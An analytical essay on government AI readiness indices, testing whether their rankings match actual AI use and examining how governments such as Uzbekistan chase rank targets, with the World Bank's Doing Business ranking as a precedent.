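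- Indices measure what is easy to count and miss informal innovation, such as Kenya's mobile money services, as well as work documented in languages other than English.
- AI changes faster than the data, and publishers update at different times.
- Most publishers apply one framework to very different countries, so that a clever medical tool for places with slow internet earns nothing.
- Every index contains political assumptions about what kind of AI future is desirable, and governments respond by investing in whatever raises their scores.

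In the March 2026 version, the last two became "context insensitivity" and "misalignment with systemic transformation".

Different definitions clearly produce different rankings, and the pattern of correlations supports this explanation best. Differences in timing can also affect rankings, since the IMF's scores rest partly on pre-pandemic surveys, while Stanford's latest data are from 2024. Several of the other problems would seriously weaken the indices' accuracy but do little to explain a low correlation, because they would make the indices wrong in the same way. If every publisher overlooks Kenya's mobile money, for example, Kenya ranks too low in every index. A high correlation therefore would not show that the indices are right.

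### A composite and a scorecard

Levy Yeyati proposes two instruments to be used together. The first is a new composite index that would take the comparable parts of existing indices, drop duplicates, sort the rest into six pillars (governance, innovation, infrastructure, skills, inclusion and adoption) and average them with equal weights. This would remove some double counting and make the structure easier to inspect, but the index would still have its sources' old survey data and gaps, and it would mix readiness with adoption.

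The second is the adaptive scorecard, which he first called an index. Its universal core would cover subjects such as electricity, connectivity, digital skills and institutions that can carry out policy. Each government would consult businesses and civil society before choosing among four modules: research and start-ups, economic growth, social protection and rights, and development in poorer countries. Another part would assess how well institutions learn and handle crises. The scorecard would track a country's progress towards its own goals, without ranks or any link to development loans.

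This modular approach fits the evidence on disagreement fairly well. If India leads on one kind of AI strength and trails on another, separate results are more informative than an average of the two. Its weakness is that governments choose their own modules and weights, so a ministry could pick the subjects it already does well in. Levy Yeyati wants consultations to guide the choice, but governments can also choose whom they consult.

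Many of the proposed indicators would be better than counting strategies. They include the share of public services that use AI, the time saved after a service adopts it, and the frequency of independent audits. But comparable figures are scarce. Fattorini and colleagues wanted to include the percentage of businesses that use AI but gave up because the surveys covered too few countries, even though they needed only 36. Levy Yeyati suggests starting with a 12-month pilot in volunteer Latin American countries, with the region's development banks and ECLAC, and expanding to 30 to 50 countries over the following two years. Most of the pilot's work would probably be collecting the data.

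## Whether readiness scores go with actual use

Comparing an index's scores with outside evidence is a better check than comparing them with the scores of other indices. If the scores measure readiness, countries with high scores should later use AI more, or use it better, than countries with low scores.

A fair test of whether readiness scores go with actual use should rely on usage figures from a later date than the scores. Those figures should not already be part of the index, as some are in Oxford Insights' 2025 edition. The test should also compare countries with similar incomes, because rich countries score higher on readiness and also tend to take up new technology sooner.

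Almost nobody collects comparable figures on AI use in public services. The closest substitutes are surveys of public servants and estimates of how many people in each country use AI.

### Public First's survey of public servants

Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) compares ten countries by surveying government workers. Public First, a British research consultancy, did the work for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, with sponsorship from Google, which sells AI tools to governments. The sponsorship may explain why the advice includes faster purchasing of cloud services, but it gives Public First no obvious reason to favour one country over another.

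The survey ran from 15 November to 5 December 2025 and reached 3,335 public sector workers, about 300 in each country. According to Public First's *Methodology*, 54% worked in local or regional government and 36% in national government. The index has five parts:

- enthusiasm, or how positive people feel about AI at work;
- education, meaning training and confidence in their own knowledge;
- enablement, meaning access to approved tools and technical support;
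- empowerment, meaning clear rules and backing from leaders;
- embedding, or how far AI is built into everyday systems and processes.

Public First rescales each answer to between 0 and 1 and averages the answers within each part. It then takes the plain average of the five parts, multiplies it by 100, and averages the resulting scores across respondents in each country. The table shows Public First's results beside the 2025 ranks from Iida and colleagues.

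| Country | Public First score | Enthusiasm | Embedding | Oxford Insights rank | Order among the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 66 | 79 | 60 | 15 | 7 |
| Singapore | 58 | 65 | 53 | 7 | 5 |
| India | 58 | 71 | 50 | 27 | 9 |
| South Africa | 55 | 63 | 50 | 65 | 10 |
| Brazil | 49 | 60 | 44 | 22 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 47 | 47 | 42 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 45 | 43 | 39 | 1 | 1 |
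| Germany | 44 | 49 | 37 | 6 | 4 |
| Japan | 43 | 51 | 37 | 14 | 6 |
| France | 42 | 46 | 36 | 2 | 2 |

The two orders are close to opposites. A rank correlation puts a number on this, running from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed ones:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a country's two positions and n is the number of countries. Singapore and India share second place, so each counts as 2.5. The squared differences add up to 263.5, which gives

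ρ = 1 − 6 × 263.5 / (10 × 99) = −0.60

### What ten countries can show

With only ten countries, a correlation of −0.60 could be due to chance. It falls short of the usual 5% significance threshold, which is about 0.65 in either direction for a sample this small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.9 to just above 0. A sample this size can reliably detect only a true correlation of about 0.8 or stronger. Public First did not choose its ten countries at random, and nine of them are in Oxford Insights' top 30.

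The result also depends on which part of the Oxford Insights index is used. The Public Sector Adoption pillar should be the best match for a survey of public servants, but its correlation with the survey results is −0.18. France scores 97 on that pillar and comes last in the survey. Without France, the correlation is +0.13.

Despite its name, the Public First index measures little actual use directly. Public First describes it as an assessment of the conditions for adoption, which makes it something of a readiness index itself, based on the judgments of staff rather than outside researchers. Scores depend heavily on how staff feel about AI. Enthusiasm accounts for 6.6 of the 24.4 points by which Saudi Arabia leads France, while access to tools and support accounts for only 2.6. In Public First's UK factsheet, *Public Sector AI Adoption*, 95% of Saudi respondents are optimistic about AI in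 the public sector, compared with 33% in France.

That optimism may be real, but people in some countries are more inclined than others to agree with positive survey statements, and officials may hesitate to criticise a project their leaders have made a national priority. Either tendency would raise scores on all five parts, and the countries do rank in a similar order on each.

Public First's recruitment method could add to the problem. It drew respondents from online panels, whose members opt in and receive a small payment. These panels miss officials who rarely go online, and there are probably more of them in India or South Africa than in Germany, so the results would make the poorer countries look more advanced than they are. Differences at the bottom of the table are also too small to mean much. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, chance alone could produce a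 3-point gap between two countries, which is the full gap between the United States and France.

Direct questions about use are more informative, though published figures for single countries are scattered. About two thirds of Saudi public sector workers report using AI every day, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia ranks first globally in public sector AI adoption* (2026). Min's *Which countries are the worst and best in the public sector AI race?* (2026) reports that about 45% of public sector workers in France never use AI at work, which means some 55% do. In the United States, 76% of public servants use AI in their personal lives and 72% of those also use it at work, so at least 55% use it at work. The United States, which leads in readiness, and France, which came last in the survey, may therefore have similar rates of use.

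The survey suggests that a high Oxford Insights rank does not guarantee that ordinary officials have AI tools and know what they may do with them. In the UK, ranked 3rd, 54% of respondents had received no AI training, and around two in five were unsure what they were allowed to use AI for. But the survey does not show that readiness reduces use.

### Apolitical's volunteers

A larger data set comes from Apolitical (2026), a learning platform for public servants. In 2025, 5,000 public servants from 26 countries completed its AI Readiness Check, a free tool that rates people and their workplaces. Anyone in government can take it through Apolitical's Government AI Campus.

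People who choose to take an AI readiness check are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Suppose 40% of a country's public servants use AI, and users are three times as likely as non-users to take the check. Among those who take it, the share of users would be

(0.40 × 3) / (0.40 × 3 + 0.60 × 1) = 67%

Another 5,000 volunteers would be just as unrepresentative, so a bigger sample would not help. The bias probably also differs between countries, which makes them harder to compare. One ministry may tell all its staff to take the check, while in another country only enthusiasts find it. The data, which cover an average of fewer than 200 people per country, can help a training department plan its courses but can't show whether governments with high readiness scores use AI more.

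### Use by the whole population

Estimates for whole populations cover far more countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* ranks Singapore second, with 60.9% of people using AI in the second half of 2025, and the United States 24th, with 28.3%. The report's text gives 54% for the United Arab Emirates, but this seems to be a mistake, since its chart and the original source, Microsoft (2026), both give 64.0%.

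The text also calls the estimates survey-based, which they are not. They come from records that Windows computers send to Microsoft. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how the company turns these into a share of everyone aged 15 to 64:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × device access × mobile scaling factor

The records show which computers visit AI sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. Misra and colleagues leave out people with less than 90 minutes of use a month. They adjust for how many people have a computer or tablet. They then adjust for phone use, assuming that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they divide their general web browsing. Finally, they subtract an estimate of the number of people counted on both phones and computers.

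Many Europeans refuse to share these records. Where the proportion who agree is below the world average, Misra and colleagues mix the country's usage figure with the global one, which pulls some countries towards the middle. If the proportion is half the average, the two figures get equal weight, so a country with 40% usage would come out at 30% if the global figure were 20%. The records are also sparse for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

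The device adjustment causes more trouble for a test of readiness. It multiplies each country's estimate by a factor, set by a form of min-max normalisation, that runs from 0.1 in the country with the fewest devices per person to 1.0 in well-equipped countries. If 40% of computer users used AI in both kinds of country, the estimate before the phone adjustment would be 4% for the country with the fewest devices and 40% for a well-equipped one. Readiness indices also give higher scores for internet access and cheap devices, so some of any correlation between readiness and these estimates would come from the formula.

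The levels of use are uncertain too. According to the same Stanford report, generative AI reached 53% adoption within three years. That figure comes from a separate survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 and is nearly twice Microsoft's estimate for the United States. Microsoft's figures are probably better for comparing countries than for estimating how many people use AI in any one of them.

Among the 30 countries with the highest AI use, as listed in Stanford's chart, the rank correlation between use and Oxford Insights' 2025 readiness scores is 0.44, or 0.52 without the United States. The correlation would probably be stronger if poor countries were included. But the comparison doesn't control for income, and Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between AI use and income per person. The scores and usage data are also from the same year, so the comparison doesn't show whether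 readiness scores predict later use.

Some of the mismatches are large:

| Country | Oxford Insights rank, 2025 | Rank in AI use, late 2025 | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 24 | 28.3% |
| Germany | 6 | 21 | 28.6% |
| Denmark | 11 | 20 | 28.7% |
| United Arab Emirates | 19 | 1 | 64.0% |
| New Zealand | 37 | 7 | 40.5% |
| Qatar | 54 | 10 | 38.3% |

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* concludes from the American case that leadership in innovation and infrastructure does not by itself bring broad adoption. The two pillars that cover these strengths make up half of the 2025 Oxford Insights score.

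AI use by a country's population is a poor guide to AI use in its government. France ranks 5th in the world for use by the population, at 44.0%, yet its public servants come last in Public First's survey. Saudi Arabia leads that survey but was not among the top 30 countries for use by the population.

### Allowing for income

*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) comes closest to testing a readiness score against AI use while controlling for income, though it measures exposure to AI rather than use. It used one of Google's language models to classify 18,797 work tasks across 124 countries by whether current technology could take over or reorganise a meaningful part of each task in that country. The IMF's index had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of income per person, and a partial correlation of 0.42 with AI exposure after controlling for income.

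This is some evidence that the IMF's scores reflect more than wealth. But exposure measures what AI could feasibly do, and the study separates it from actual adoption. A language model that reads a country's name may also rely on a general impression of how modern the country is, and similar impressions influence the opinion surveys in the IMF's index.

The 0.91 is much higher than the 0.66 or so implied by Levy Yeyati's regressions. If it is right, income also explains more of the agreement between the IMF and Oxford Insights than his figures suggested. It makes any test harder, because only

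1 − 0.91² = 17%

of the variance in IMF scores is then unrelated to income. In a regression that includes both, the margin of error on the effect of readiness would be about 1 / √0.17, or 2.4 times, as wide as it would be if the two were unrelated. A researcher would need roughly six times as many countries to make up for it.

Studies of firms show a similar gap in the evidence. The Milken Institute, an American think tank, found that scores for the quality of a country's institutions account for about 72% of the variation in how many businesses go beyond basic uses of AI. This strong association supports including government quality in a readiness index. But the analysis covers only about 18 countries and doesn't control for income or any other variable. Institutional quality was also the best of the five predictors the institute examined, and picking the best of several tends to overstate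 how well it predicts.

Controlling for income also takes some care. *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* argues that the link between GDP per capita and AI adoption varies with a country's level of income, and that middle-income countries already use AI more than their income would predict. A regression that assumes the same linear relationship between income and AI use in every country could therefore attribute to a readiness index a pattern that is due to income.

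No published study seems to have tested whether a readiness score predicts the use of AI in public services among countries with similar incomes. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of generative AI in European workplaces, compares countries by computer use, training, education and output per worker, but it tests these factors separately and does not use a readiness score. It uses output figures from 2019 so that AI cannot have affected them. The World Bank's work on overperformers uses a readiness score, but as the outcome to be explained.

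### Three replies

Defenders of the indices can argue that it is too early to judge. Electricity and computers took decades to change how offices worked, and a government that trains its staff today may see the benefit in 2030. South Korea fits this account, since it ranks 5th on readiness but only 25.9% of its population used AI in the first half of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, the share had reached 40.6%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). A country with fast networks and a skilled population can evidently catch up within a year.

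The same case also suggests that the indices miss improvements in AI models themselves. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) attributes the growth in Asia partly to AI models getting better at Asian languages. That improvement came largely from AI developers, and many governments could have done little to bring it about. A publisher who replies that readiness takes time to turn into use also needs to say how long, because otherwise no result can count against its index. Oxford Insights has published worldwide ranks since 2019, and the IMF's scores describe 2023, so researchers could already test both against use in 2026.

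Another reply, which is hard to dispute, is that use is not the same as benefit. Three quarters of the public servants in Public First's survey use AI, but only 18% think their government uses it very effectively. Some of the use is a sign of bad management. Among enthusiastic users in workplaces that provide few tools, 70% use AI for their work without their manager knowing. A government that keeps a chatbot away from asylum decisions until someone has tested it will have lower use and may well be better prepared. This is a good reason to reject a simple count of users as the test, and to ask for evidence of benefit, particularly from Oxford Insights, whose current question is about benefiting the public.

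Publishers can also answer that they never meant to make forecasts. Iida and colleagues call their framework normative, and a checklist of sensible measures can be useful without predicting which countries will do well. A data protection law, for example, is worth having even if it slows adoption. But "readiness" and "preparedness" refer to the future, and governments are told that raising their scores will help them use AI. If countries with higher scores did no better later, the total score would give officials no reason to adopt the items on the checklist, and they would have to justify each one separately.

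### What a proper test would need

A good test would take a service that many countries provide, such as deciding disability benefit claims, and measure its results before and after offices begin using AI.

The obvious measure of error rates is the share of decisions reversed on appeal, but that share falls when appealing is difficult. To measure error rates reliably, independent reviewers would have to recheck a random sample of decisions, including those nobody challenged.

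Waiting times should run from the first application to the final decision. An average can hide the longest waits, so researchers would also need the waiting time for the slowest tenth of cases.

*Take-up* is the share of people entitled to a service who receive it. The number of conversations with a government chatbot is a poor measure of take-up, because people who can't get an answer may come back several times.

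Waiting times, error rates and take-up are best read together, because an AI system that wrongly rejects claims within minutes would cut waiting times while raising errors and lowering take-up. Satisfaction surveys can add to these figures but not replace them. The consultancy BCG found that satisfaction with digital services is higher in countries whose citizens think their government is adopting AI at about the right pace. But the same citizens answered both questions, and people who are pleased with their government will tend to answer both favourably.

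With such data, a researcher could estimate

improvement = a + b × earlier readiness score + c × log income + d × starting level

for the same service in each country. The starting level matters because a slow service has more room to improve. If b were clearly above zero, better-prepared countries would be improving faster than others with similar incomes and similar services. To show that AI caused the improvement, the researcher would also need to compare offices that received the system early with similar offices that received it later.

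The small number of countries is a serious obstacle. If the true partial correlation between readiness and improvement were 0.3, a researcher would need about 85 countries for an 80% chance of detecting it. With only the 36 governments that answered the OECD's questionnaire, the researcher would have that chance only if the correlation were about 0.45 or more. Most of those governments also do not measure the effects of their AI.

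## How governments respond to being ranked

Several governments have made a higher rank an official goal, although nobody has shown that a higher readiness score leads to better public services. A rank is easy to announce, and a country with a middling global rank can still be first in its region. When Egypt placed 51st in the 2025 Government AI Readiness Index, the Middle East AI News headline said it was first in Africa. Saudi Arabia was first in the Middle East and North Africa, and Uzbekistan had been first in Central Asia the year before.

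### Rank targets in national strategies

Saudi Arabia launched its AI strategy in 2020, aiming to be among the top 15 nations in AI by 2030, according to Sharma's *Saudi Arabia unveils national strategy for data and AI*. The government's own *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020) describes the aim more loosely, as a leading position among the world's pioneering data and AI economies.

Whether Saudi Arabia has reached the top 15 depends on the index. It ranks 15th in the corrected 2025 edition of the Government AI Readiness Index, five years ahead of schedule, but it is not among the top 30 countries by share of people who use AI. Ajel's *SDAIA Report* highlights the country's first place for government strategy in Tortoise's 2023 index. A government can raise its score for strategy much faster than its score for research or talent.

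*Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services* (Arab News, 2025) quotes an official of the country's data and AI authority, who credits a "deliberate whole-of-government approach". The article also mentions AI infrastructure, which costs far more than writing a strategy. There is no good evidence that Saudi Arabia pursued its rank mainly through documents.

Uzbekistan's target is more precise because it names the index. *On the approval of the Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, a resolution the President of Uzbekistan signed on 14 October 2024, commits the country to reaching the top 50 of the Government AI Readiness Index by 2030. It also sets targets for AI software sales ($1.5 billion), research laboratories (10) and the share of services on the government's online portal that use AI (10%). The resolution makes the digital minister personally accountable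 for carrying it out.

Uzbekistan rose from 87th in 2023 to 70th in 2024, and its president attributed the rise to the country's AI strategy and a new AI centre. The strategy probably did help, but likely because the index gives credit for having one. The strategy was less than three months old at the end of 2024, too little time to have changed much else.

The size of the rise fits this explanation. The Tashkent Times lists Uzbekistan among the countries that completed a strategy in 2024 after having one in development in 2023. In those years, a published strategy was worth 8.33 points, and a forthcoming one seems to have been worth half that. A brochure on AI from the Government of Uzbekistan (2025) gives the country's 2023 total as 43.79. An extra 4.17 points would have put it at about 74th in that year's table, and an extra 8.33 at about 65th. It came 70th in 2024, so the strategy could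 account for most or all of the rise.

Uzbekistan did not necessarily publish the strategy for the points. The same resolution grants the digital ministry an interest-free loan of $50 million for AI, orders other ministries to hand over data by May 2025 and requires new computing capacity by May 2026. The government would not need such expensive measures just to get credit for publishing a document.

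In *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026), the president's office reported in August that Uzbekistan had risen 25 places to 62nd, and repeated the goal of reaching the top 50. The comparison spans the index's 2025 redesign, so part of the rise may come from the new method. UzDaily's *Uzbekistan Improves Its Ranking in Global Government AI Readiness Index* gives the six pillar scores. The last column combines these scores with the weights recovered earlier to show how much each pillar could still add to the total.

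| Pillar | Uzbekistan's score, 2025 | Share of the total | Points still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | 80.50 | 10% | 1.95 |
| Governance | 79.13 | 15% | 3.13 |
| AI Infrastructure | 45.87 | 25% | 13.53 |
| Public Sector Adoption | 64.42 | 15% | 5.34 |
| Development and Diffusion | 38.72 | 25% | 15.32 |
| Resilience | 39.61 | 10% | 6.04 |

Uzbekistan's total was 54.69. In the December 2025 version of the table, the Philippines was 49th with 57.76 and Egypt 51st with 57.5, so about three more points would have put Uzbekistan in the top 50. It could get them by raising Policy Capacity to 95 and Governance to 90:

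0.10 × (95 − 80.50) + 0.15 × (90 − 79.13) = 3.08

To gain as much from AI Infrastructure alone, Uzbekistan would have to raise that score by about 12 points, from 46 to 58. That would probably require building data centres and power supplies, whereas much of the first route is adopting plans and rules. Most of the points Uzbekistan lacks are in the expensive pillars, but a government that cares only about reaching 50th place has little need to pursue them.

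Uzbekistan ranks much lower on actual use of AI. It came 141st of 147 economies in the second half of 2025, with 6.3% of working-age people using AI, according to UzDaily's *Uzbekistan Among Global AI Laggers*. The figure comes from Microsoft, whose method lowers its estimates for countries with few computers, so the true share may be higher. Even so, the gap of 79 places suggests that the top-50 target is a poor guide to how far AI has spread. The target for AI in the government's online services is closer to what citizens would notice, though adding a chatbot that nobody needs would count towards it too.

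A government can also choose which index to target. In November 2024, Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan ranks lowest in Central Asia in Global AI Readiness Index* (2024) reported on a ranking led by Singapore, Denmark and the United States, the same countries that lead the IMF's index. Shortly afterwards, Uzbekistan came first in the region on the Oxford Insights index, which gave much more credit for having a strategy.

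Malaysia shows the opposite risk, that a publisher changes the index while a government is trying to climb it. The Malaysian government is drafting an action plan for 2026 to 2030, partly to improve its global AI rankings, according to The Sun's *Malaysia aims for regional AI leadership with 2026–2030 action plan*. At the time, the digital minister told parliament that Malaysia was 24th in the Government AI Readiness Index. Cruz gives its December 2025 rank as 37th, and the corrected table has it 38th. The index was redesigned between the two results, so Malaysia may have fallen without doing anything worse than before. A target written as a score on named indicators would at least have shown what had changed.

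Levy Yeyati warns that rankings may lead countries to "invest for the index". Uzbekistan's case shows how this could happen and why it is hard to prove. The easiest step was to publish a strategy, but a government that sincerely wanted to use AI would probably have started there too.

### Inviting governments to submit evidence

In "An index only measures what it can see", posted on its website on 4 August 2026, Oxford Insights explained why it was inviting governments to submit evidence for the next index. A researcher in Britain can find a published strategy, but not an AI system that officials use internally, such as South Korea's tool for drafting requests for bids. Submissions could also bring in documents that exist only in Uzbek or Khmer.

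A single accepted document could matter a good deal. In the January 2026 correction, a single question apparently raised the Philippines' Governance score by 12.5 points. At a weight of 15%, that is

0.15 × 12.5 = 1.9 points

on the total. Around 50th to 60th place, where there were about four countries to a point, such a change would move a country by roughly eight places.

The scheme's main danger is that governments with more staff will gain most. Each government has to find documents for 69 indicators, translate them and explain what they show. Saudi Arabia's AI authority has a strategy office whose head comments on the index in the press, while a Pacific island state may have one official for all digital policy. If both have equally good unpublished evidence, the larger administration is more likely to submit it, and the smaller one will fall in the ranking even though nothing has changed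 there.

Governments will also submit only evidence that raises their scores. They will not report that the ethics board has stopped meeting or that the ministry abandoned its chatbot. Checking each submission for accuracy would not remove this bias, because a set of genuine documents can still be flattering if it omits unfavorable evidence. Researchers would also have to look for contrary evidence, and put equal effort into researching countries that sent nothing.

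Requiring a public link for every claim would let outsiders check the scores, but it would also exclude internal systems that government submissions could help to reveal. As a compromise, Oxford Insights could accept confidential evidence for the written country analysis but only public evidence for the score. It could also publish the totals with and without submissions, which would separate real progress from better reporting and show whether large administrations had gained most from submitting.

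### Advising governments and ranking them

Oxford Insights earns money by advising governments. Its homepage lists a project for the Government of Kenya and the United Nations Development Programme to build AI capacity in Kenya's public sector. It also lists work for Bulgaria's e-government ministry and for British departments including health and justice. The company therefore ranks some of its own clients and many potential ones.

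No source shows that a government received a better score because it was a client. Kenya, one of the clients, ranks 68th, which hardly suggests special treatment, but one country's rank is not enough evidence either way. Working with governments may well improve the index, since people who have built services with officials know what a strategy leaves out. The company names these clients openly, so readers can compare the list with the rankings.

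The conflict of interest exists even if everyone behaves well. A government with a low score may decide it needs advice, and the publisher of the score is an obvious source. Public praise raises a similar difficulty. In The Astana Times' *What It Takes to Be AI Ready Government?*, Oxford Insights' chief executive, Richard Stirling, calls Kazakhstan's AI programmes "a pretty comprehensive suite of initiatives", adding that time will tell how they turn out. The remark is reasonable, but a government can quote it much like a rank. Useful safeguards for any publisher in this position would be to bar staff who work for a government from scoring it and to print a list of paying clients beside the ranking.

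In October 2026 the company proposed a City AI Readiness Index based on a new study of Abu Dhabi. The announcement, *Cities Integrating AI Into Public Services With No Common Framework* (2026), argues that cities are adopting AI without a shared way to assess their readiness. City governments run many of the services people use most, so a city index could be more informative than a national one.

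Abu Dhabi is an unusual model because it is rich and its government can build services in ways that an elected council with a small budget cannot. If the framework reflects what Abu Dhabi does well, Abu Dhabi will score well on it, even if nobody intended this. Testing the framework in a few poorer cities before ranking any would reduce the problem. Any ranking that follows should also state prominently who paid for the Abu Dhabi study and whether the city could comment on the framework before publication.

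### The precedent of Doing Business

The World Bank's Doing Business ranking is the best documented case of how a popular index affects governments and its publisher. The bank published the first report in 2003, and the last covered 190 economies. The bank asked lawyers, accountants and officials how long a standard small company would need for tasks such as registering, getting a building permit or paying taxes, and how much each would cost. Høyland, Moene and Willumsen estimated the ranking's margins of error and found them wide.

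Governments responded on a large scale to the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. Its final edition, from 2019, counted 294 reforms in 115 economies within a year. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place to 50th by 2015 and 20th by 2018. Russia reached 28th in the final edition, but its score on Transparency International's corruption index stayed at 28 out of 100 over roughly the same period. The two indices measure different things, and Russia did make it easier to register a company or connect to the power grid. Still, few investors would have guessed from its higher ranking that corruption was as bad as before.

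Rules and practice could also differ within the subjects Doing Business covered. In *Deals versus Rules* (2015), the economists Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the Doing Business figures with the World Bank's own surveys of firms. They found almost no relationship between the time the rules implied for tasks such as getting a building permit and the time firms reported. Many firms reached a deal with officials instead of following the procedure. A yes-or-no question about whether a country has an AI strategy has the same weakness, because a yes doesn't show whether the government follows the strategy.

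Chile's rank in the World Bank's Doing Business index moved between 25th and 57th over about a decade. It tended to fall under the left-wing president Michelle Bachelet and rise under the right-wing Sebastián Piñera. In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the bank's chief economist, told *The Wall Street Journal* that changes to the method had been unfair to Chile, and apologised. He later said he had not meant to accuse anyone of political manipulation, and an outside review for the bank found none. When Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, recalculated the ranks using the same method and set of countries throughout, most of the swings disappeared.

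A change of method can embarrass a government even if nobody cheats. The World Bank added new questions to its Doing Business ranking, for example on what happens after a firm files its taxes, and Chile did badly on some of them. Chilean politicians had treated the rank as a measure of their economic policies. Malaysia's 14-place fall in the 2025 Government AI Readiness Index could mislead voters in the same way.

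In August 2020 the World Bank suspended its Doing Business report after finding irregular changes to the data. A review published that December corrected the figures for four countries. China should have ranked 85th instead of 78th in the 2018 edition. In the 2020 edition, Saudi Arabia should have ranked 63rd instead of 62nd and Azerbaijan 28th instead of 34th, while the United Arab Emirates stayed 16th.

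The law firm WilmerHale then investigated for the bank. Its September 2021 report found that senior leaders had pressed staff to improve China's result while the bank was negotiating a capital increase that needed China's support. It named Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive and now head of the IMF, among those who applied pressure. She rejected the findings, and the IMF's executive board concluded that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role. The bank ended Doing Business the same month the report came out.

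The World Bank had also sold advice to governments that wanted to improve their Doing Business results. In 2021, a panel of outside academics reviewed the method and told the bank to stop, because an organisation should not score countries while taking payment to coach them on their scores. There is no evidence that Oxford Insights sells coaching on its index, but the panel's reasoning is a good argument for keeping the company's advisory work separate from its scoring.

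The bank's replacement, Business Ready (B-READY), first appeared in October 2024 with results for 50 economies. It scores each economy on its regulations, its public services and how efficiently both work in practice, and it surveys firms as well as experts. The bank publishes the detailed data so that outsiders can recalculate the scores. It does not combine the three pillars into one overall rank, so ministers have no official overall rank to cite. Journalists can still average the pillars themselves, just as they ranked countries on the IMF's AI index against the IMF's advice.

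AI readiness indices share several features with Doing Business. Their ranks are easy to announce, documents and formal rules can raise a score before anything changes in practice, and a new method can move a country many places. Doing Business handled changes in method better, because the World Bank usually recalculated the previous year's results for comparison. Oxford Insights did not do this in its 2025 report.

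The pressures on the publishers differ too. The World Bank ranked its own shareholders, including China, whose support for a capital increase was worth billions of dollars. Oxford Insights has no such shareholders, but it is much smaller, so a single government contract may matter more to it. Governments also had stronger reasons to care about Doing Business. They believed that investors read it, and the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, used some of its data when deciding which countries could receive grants. AI readiness ranks do not yet seem to influence investment or grants.

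### Whether rankings change policy

Reforms that follow a ranking might have happened without it. In *Politics by Number* (2015), the political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons tried to isolate the effect of ranking by studying the United States' annual report on human trafficking, which grades governments on their efforts against trafficking and puts some of them on a "watch list". Because the report did not cover every country from the start, they could compare countries inside and outside it. They also followed the same countries as their grades changed. They measured whether and when each country made trafficking a crime.

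Countries were more likely to pass such a law once the report included them, and even more likely if they were on the watch list. The United States can withhold some aid from countries with the worst grade, so fear of losing it may explain part of the response. But the watch list is only a warning, which suggests that bad publicity also had an effect. The countries that the report covered early may also have differed from the rest in ways that the statistics did not capture.

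In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), Kelley, Simmons and Rush Doshi found that governments changed their business rules in response to being publicly ranked by Doing Business, and that some set up special units to manage the effort. They ran an experiment with American portfolio managers to test whether ranks affected how investors viewed a country. They also traced how India organised ministries around its rank. India rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years and began ranking its own states on the same subject. Its politicians expected a better rank to impress both investors and voters.

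This research makes it likely that AI rankings affect what governments do, at least where responding takes little time or money. Both studies are mainly about laws and regulations, which a government can change by decision, so they are weaker evidence that a ranking can improve things that take many years and a lot of money, such as engineering schools. They suggest that AI rankings would lead to more strategies and ethics frameworks, and both did multiply after 2019. But ChatGPT and the example of neighbouring countries would also have produced more strategies. The effect of the index would be hard to isolate from these other causes, partly because Oxford Insights went from ranking OECD members to ranking nearly every country in a single edition, which left few comparable countries unranked.

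Rankings are still useful to officials who want money for unglamorous work, such as cleaning up records or extending broadband. These officials have to compete with ministries that can point to hospitals and roads, and a president will notice a low score. Uzbekistan's brochure reports that 80% of the indicators in the Technology Sector pillar were a problem for the country and needed urgent action. The brochure followed a resolution that included both a rank target and a $50 million loan. The target may not have caused the loan, but it gave the ministry a reason to ask for money and a date by which to show results.

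A government can also use an index without trying to raise its rank. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya AI Strategy 2025–2030* (2025) presents the country's Oxford Insights results alongside its UNESCO assessment results. Combining them is sensible because the scores show roughly where Kenya trails other countries and the assessment can explain why.

The attention a ranking brings helps neglected foundations, such as broadband, only if improving them raises the score. Broadband counted for far less than a national AI strategy in the 2023 index, so an official arguing for better networks could not have promised much of a rise. The 2025 weights are better because AI Infrastructure counts for a quarter of the total. But networks take years to build and a new ranking comes out about once a year, so the work may not improve a country's position in the next one.
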